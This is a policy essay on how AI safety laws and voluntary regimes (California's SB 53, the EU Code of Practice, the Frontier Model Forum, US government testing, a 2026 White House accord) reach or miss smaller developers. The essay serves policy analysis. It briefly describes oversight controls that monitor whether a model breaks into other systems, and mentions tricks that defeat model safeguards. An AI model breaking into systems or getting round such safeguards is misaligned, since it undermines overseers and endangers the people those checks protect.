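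In February 2026, a month after California's law took effect, Anthropic moved in the other direction on one point by dropping its promise to pause. The law allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's stated concern was competition, which can explain the change without assuming that its lawyers wanted a promise that would be harder to break. But a law that penalises broken promises and doesn't set a minimum for what companies must promise makes such changes more attractive.

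### What outsiders can learn about compliance

Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework on its website, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it. California's public-records law doesn't apply to incident reports, whistleblowers' reports or the summaries of risks from internal use. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The law covers perhaps five to eight companies, and readers may learn from this information that something went wrong but not at which company.

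*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to carrying out SB 53 that the Carnegie Endowment published in November. It treats several basic matters as choices California still has to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer helped to write the California report that inspired the law, and other contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. The contributors know the subject well but are hardly neutral about whether the approach can work.

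The guide presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law could succeed even if no company ran an extra test in its first year. But it would gather very little evidence about smaller developers, because they don't have to send the state any assessments.

### The effect on smaller firms

All four companies in Maynard's study are large by revenue, and so is every company that the states require to write a framework. American law could only indirectly change how a firm with less than $500 million in revenue assesses risk. The firm might copy the leading companies' documents, or prepare early because it expects to grow past the threshold.

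The EU can require an assessment from a firm with little revenue, but outsiders may not see the result. Mistral, for example, could have given the AI Office a framework in confidence, so the lack of a public one doesn't show that European law has had no effect on the company.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed much of Z.ai's safety work to Chinese regulation, which suggests that regulation can get a developer with little revenue to do more safety work. But Z.ai still received an F for risk assessment, so the reviewers saw little sign of serious testing for dangerous capabilities.

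The law may have changed what Naver, which is small only by training compute, assesses. Naver replaced its first framework six months after South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, and the new one sorts services by the Act's high-impact areas. Naver says it made the change because its products now combine many models, which would be a good reason to assess services whatever the law required. But if the Act did shape the new framework, it shifted Naver's attention from catastrophic harms towards everyday ones.

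## What keeps smaller firms out of safety regimes, and what would bring them in?

Smaller developers can easily join a safety regime that requires only a signature, but the arrangements that provide government testing or confidential warnings about new threats include only large companies and leading laboratories. American law doesn't require most small firms to assess catastrophic risk, so whether they do depends heavily on voluntary arrangements.

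In this table, "smaller" refers to training compute for the Seoul commitments and to revenue for the other four.

| Arrangement | Companies taking part | Smaller developers among them | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | At least 10 | Promise to publish a framework |
| EU Code of Practice | 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter only | About 13 | Sign a form and follow the Code |
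| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | None | Build frontier models, show a safety record and pay for at least three years |
| US government testing agreements | 5 | None | Negotiate terms and hand over models before release |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | None | Set up four layers of controls and audits |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in all five regimes. Cohere and Mistral take part in two, the Seoul commitments and the Code, while Magic, Naver, G42 and Z.ai signed only the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba take part in none. Alibaba is a large company, so size can't be the only reason firms stay out.

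### What joining involves

The Seoul commitments were the easiest to join, since a company paid no fee and didn't have to test anything first. But nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise, and only four of the ten smaller signatories are known to have published a framework.

Any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the EU Code by emailing a form. In return, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code, so the company does not have to prove its compliance another way. About 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, according to Euronews journalist Kroet (2025). In September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, with no explanation for the drop.

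Small firms make up most of that list, but signing requires few of them to assess systemic risk. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, and it doesn't identify which signatories those are. Mistral is the most likely of the small signatories to have such a model, because it trains large general-purpose models to compete with the leading developers. Black Forest Labs and Bria AI mainly make image generators, and Pleias specialises in small language models. For firms like these, signing mostly means documenting their models and respecting copyright.

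If one of Cohere's models passed the compute threshold, Cohere, as a signatory, would have to examine the weapons risks that its own framework leaves out.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on safety and security, is much harder to enter. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). According to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must already publish guidelines for evaluating risks, have a review process that can delay a release, and support outside evaluations. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

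The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement would not keep every smaller developer out. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 probably met that test when it came out in April 2026, since it scored higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, which was then only eight months old. Moonshot would have had more trouble meeting the Forum's requirements for a safety record.

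Money could be another obstacle. Member fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $3 million in the 2025 financial year. If six members split that equally, each would pay $500,000 a year. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 2.5% of it on membership, on top of the cost of testing, though the Forum might well charge a small firm less.

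Members get useful information for their money. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempted theft, and newly discovered dangerous abilities. If OpenAI found a trick that defeated the safeguards on many companies' models, it could warn Google and Anthropic in confidence, while a start-up with the same weakness might not hear about it until it was public.

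The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 that give government specialists access to models before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, and CAISI can test them in classified environments. A small firm could struggle to arrange secure access, or to interest the government in its model at all.

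The White House accord, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, involves the heaviest internal machinery. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each promised four layers of oversight:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other systems.
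2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

A company with 15 employees could monitor its model, but it could hardly staff a separate team to check the monitoring, and its board might consist of two founders and an investor. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It also leaves the largest companies a lot of freedom. It names no common auditor and no single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which could easily afford all four layers, aren't among the signatories.

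### Should small firms be exempt?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, American policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) expects rules written for today's leading developers to end up covering firms that can't comply with them. Ball argues that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold that covers a handful of models now will cover many more in a few years. If large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and their smaller competitors can't, safety rules will entrench the companies that already dominate the market.

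Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, starting with the few at the frontier. Officials can keep track of a small group without a huge increase in staff, and he thinks the leaders' practices will become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. Ball has since joined OpenAI, one of the incumbents, according to the contributor list in the Carnegie guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

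The entrenchment argument has limited force against the current American laws, because their revenue threshold exempts most firms that couldn't afford an assessment. It applies better to Europe, where the threshold isn't based on revenue. The Commission can amend that threshold as technology advances. But Ball doubts that adjustable thresholds solve the problem, since companies now update their models almost weekly and it is increasingly unclear what counts as one model.

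Bommasani and colleagues are more worried about leaving out capable developers with few staff, such as DeepSeek. Attackers could also use an exemption for small firms to work out where to find a capable model that nobody has assessed.

Ball's own figures make this gap look worse. He estimates that AI methods become around 400% more efficient each year. If that means the same ability takes a fifth as much compute each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 4 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss capable models as training becomes more efficient, while catching more mediocre ones as large training runs become common.

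Those who favour exemptions reasonably reply that new dangers usually appear at the frontier first. Ball therefore thinks that close study of the leading models gives the state a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. Testers are also scarce, and a regulator that sent them to hundreds of small firms would have fewer left for Astra or Mythos. But a preview only helps if someone acts on it. When a small developer prepares to publish the weights of a model with a similar ability some months later, somebody still has to check the model first.

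A draft US bill could prolong the gap between large and small developers. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft that would require top frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits twice a year. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, including those in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would put much more pressure on OpenAI and Google than those states do. But if Congress passed it in that form, California could not extend its law to smaller firms during those three years, even if the state's own annual reviews recommended it.

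### Duties that rise in tiers

A third group would vary the duties with how close a developer is to the frontier. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor must take on trust. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential information and examines the company as a whole, including its internal use of models. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, but an auditor at the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company.

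They recommend the first level for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They say the companies closest to the frontier should soon aim for the second level. By that definition, Z.ai and Moonshot would need an audit, but a start-up whose model only matched the original GPT-4 would not.

This handles DeepSeek better than a revenue threshold does, spares firms whose models are years behind, and fits the evidence on marginal risk more closely.

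The lowest tier would still be expensive. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the peak of current practice, so a small firm near the frontier would have to begin by matching the best assessments done today. They also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and auditors to return after major releases or serious incidents. Repeat audits are sensible for products that change every few weeks, but the firm would have to pay for each one. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business if audits became normal.

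A cheaper second tier, like the one in METR's template for "pre-frontier" developers, would solve part of this problem, as long as someone checks that the firms in it test their models properly.

The three camps disagree less than they appear to. Ball, Bommasani and two SaferAI researchers are all listed as contributors to the auditing proposal. The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily agree with every claim, but all four were willing to help develop a plan that bases a company's duties on its models rather than its headcount.

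### Simpler terms and shared tests

Reducing paperwork is the most modest remedy. The European Code lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. They may be excused from some reporting, for example, and can ask the AI Office for support. This saves staff time, which may be scarcer than money at a small firm.

Few firms can use these terms for systemic risk, because a company has to be small and also have a model in the upper tier. A start-up with wealthy investors and only a few dozen employees could still afford to train such a model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. There is no public record of how many firms have used the simpler terms, so their effect is unknown.

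Shared tests remove a larger cost, because a firm doesn't have to hire virologists to write its own questions. SecureBio developed the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic uses, with money from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that four large AI companies and several philanthropic donors set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, which now manages the fund, says that safety teams, regulators and academics can use the questions. A start-up could therefore run the same first test as Anthropic for little more than the cost of an engineer and some computing time.

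The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. In principle, many companies could use the results at no more cost than one. But the annual report doesn't say how many outside developers use the virology test, so it isn't clear whether many small firms have used the results.

Shared tests have two weaknesses. The first is that some questions are too dangerous to publish. Another grant recipient has written about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, and the Forum was holding back the dataset until it had reviewed whether the prompts would help an attacker. Smaller firms may have trouble getting such material if they don't belong to the expert networks that receive it. The second weakness is that written tests can't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

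The Frontier Model Forum also publishes free guidance. By July 2026, its *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. One brief from that month, on testing for weapons and cyber risks in several languages, could be useful to a company like Naver. One of the reports sets out four signs that a risk belongs in a framework: the model adds to the risk, the harm could be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen suddenly or be impossible to undo. The Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. Cohere could have applied these criteria to biological weapons without accepting every study it found weak.

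Nobody has shown that free guidance brings in firms that weren't already interested. METR's template was available to Mistral and DeepSeek too, and neither had published a framework by June 2026.

### Help with drafting

METR and SaferAI advised G42 directly on its framework, which scored more than twice as high in SaferAI's study as the frameworks of the other three companies that train with far less compute.

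G42's experience is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, but it is only one case, and one of the advisers did the scoring. G42 is a wealthy technology group, so it may have been able to act on advice that a start-up could not. It also accepted outside help, which suggests that its managers already wanted a serious framework. An adviser can supply knowledge to a willing firm but can't give a reluctant one a reason to start writing a framework.

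Extending the experiment would cost little compared with an uplift trial. An organisation such as METR could help several start-ups write frameworks. A different organisation could then grade these against the frameworks of similar firms that had no help. It would also have to check a year later whether the firms had run the tests they promised.

### Public testing and pooled auditors

Public testing covers the steps that small firms find hardest, because the government supplies specialists, secure facilities and, in some cases, classified knowledge about weapons. Leading developers have long used it, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation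 without guardrails.

Small firms have so far benefited little from government testing. All five companies with American testing agreements can pay for tests themselves. CAISI did test Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, but only after its release, so Z.ai could not use the results to add safeguards beforehand.

A government institute could reserve some of its testing time for smaller developers. It might run a short set of tests on any model whose developer planned to publish the weights, and do a full evaluation only if the results were worrying. This would leave less time for testing leading models. Reserving time makes most sense for firms within about a year of the frontier, because a first test of their models has a fair chance of finding something worrying.

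If governments don't pay, small firms could share the cost. Suppose a panel of weapons experts costs $2 million a year to maintain and another $100,000 for each model it examines. A firm that hired the panel alone to examine one model would pay $2.1 million. If ten firms shared the panel and each had one model examined, each would pay $300,000. These figures are invented, but the saving is large whenever most of the cost is in maintaining the panel.

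A shared panel could also be more independent, because no single firm would pay enough to have much influence over it. It would need a neutral organiser, because AI companies that exchange information directly risk breaking competition law, as Ball warns. The firms would also have to trust the panel not to reveal one firm's weaknesses to another.

Small developers have not yet tested this idea on any visible scale. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors form consortia when one organisation lacks the necessary expertise. This would be a start, though they propose it to improve audits rather than to make them cheaper. They also want an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Without these, a small firm cannot easily tell whether a cheap auditor is competent, and may choose the auditor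 least likely to find a problem.

### Protection for honest firms

A firm that tests a model for dangers may create evidence against itself. If its staff record that the model gives useful advice on explosives and the firm releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer may later show that record to a jury. A firm that ran no tests has no such record. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a company from some penalties if it behaves responsibly, could remove this reason not to test.

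California gives developers a narrow legal protection. A developer doesn't break the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. This protects a small frontier developer that reports a test honestly and turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't protect the developer if a victim sues over the harm itself.

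Ball proposes much broader protection. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers that choose to apply. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. The certifiers would compete on matters such as cost and technical standards, and Ball includes safeguards to keep them from lowering their standards to win clients.

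The offer would probably attract large companies more than small ones, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, to use invented figures, that misuse of a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of leading to a $1 billion judgment against its developer. A large company's expected loss is $1 million a year, so it would pay $500,000 for certification that removed the risk. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it would save money by not paying for certification.

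Open-weight developers would have a further problem. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests as a safeguard that good governance might include, but acknowledges that these developers often can't do it. A certifier would have to write different standards for them or turn many of them away.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a more limited safe harbour for people who do safety research and audits in good faith, provided auditors follow established practice. They want to avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue. The safe harbour would help outsiders who test the models of obscure firms, especially if a firm might otherwise threaten legal action. Neither this proposal nor Ball's has produced results yet.

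### Giving small firms a reason to join

Most of these remedies make assessment cheaper, but some companies skip even the cheap steps, which shows that cost is often not the main obstacle. A small firm may also need a reason to accept the help.

Customers can give smaller firms a reason to join safety regimes. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for sensitive areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle whether ordinary insurance covers harm from AI, since an insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to ask what the company tested. Purchasing rules would affect Cohere quickly because it sells to businesses and public bodies. They would do little to change the behaviour of a developer that gives its model away, since it has no contract to lose.

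The European Code offers a different incentive, a predictable relationship with the regulator. Many small firms have signed, which suggests that this appeals to them, but most have no model that the safety chapter covers. The Code would test the incentive better if more small signatories trained models above the threshold.

### Who writes the rules?

Small firms have had some say in Europe. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including small and medium-sized businesses. The Commission doesn't say there how many of them were small developers or whether the experts took their advice. Signatories have since formed a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the Code consistently. A small company that wants to influence how officials interpret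 the rules therefore has a reason to sign.

Large developers are much better represented than small ones in the United States. The Frontier Model Forum's operating board has one person from each of its six members. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but between September 2024 and March 2026 it answered five requests for comment from the US government, on subjects such as testing standards and the security of AI agents. It also has a full-time director who can testify before Congress. A start-up that wanted to answer the same requests would have to take someone off product work.

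Independent researchers don't necessarily make up for the absence of small developers. The writing and advisory groups for the Carnegie guide to California's law include people from universities, think tanks and testing organisations, but nobody in either group is listed as working for a small AI developer. The contributors may understand small firms' problems well, but they don't have to run those firms under the rules they recommend.

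The accord could widen this difference. Its six signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Yeni Şafak reports that the document allows governments to make its measures law later. If that happens, a start-up could have to follow audit standards that Google, Nvidia and four other very large companies developed for firms with independent board committees and thousands of staff.
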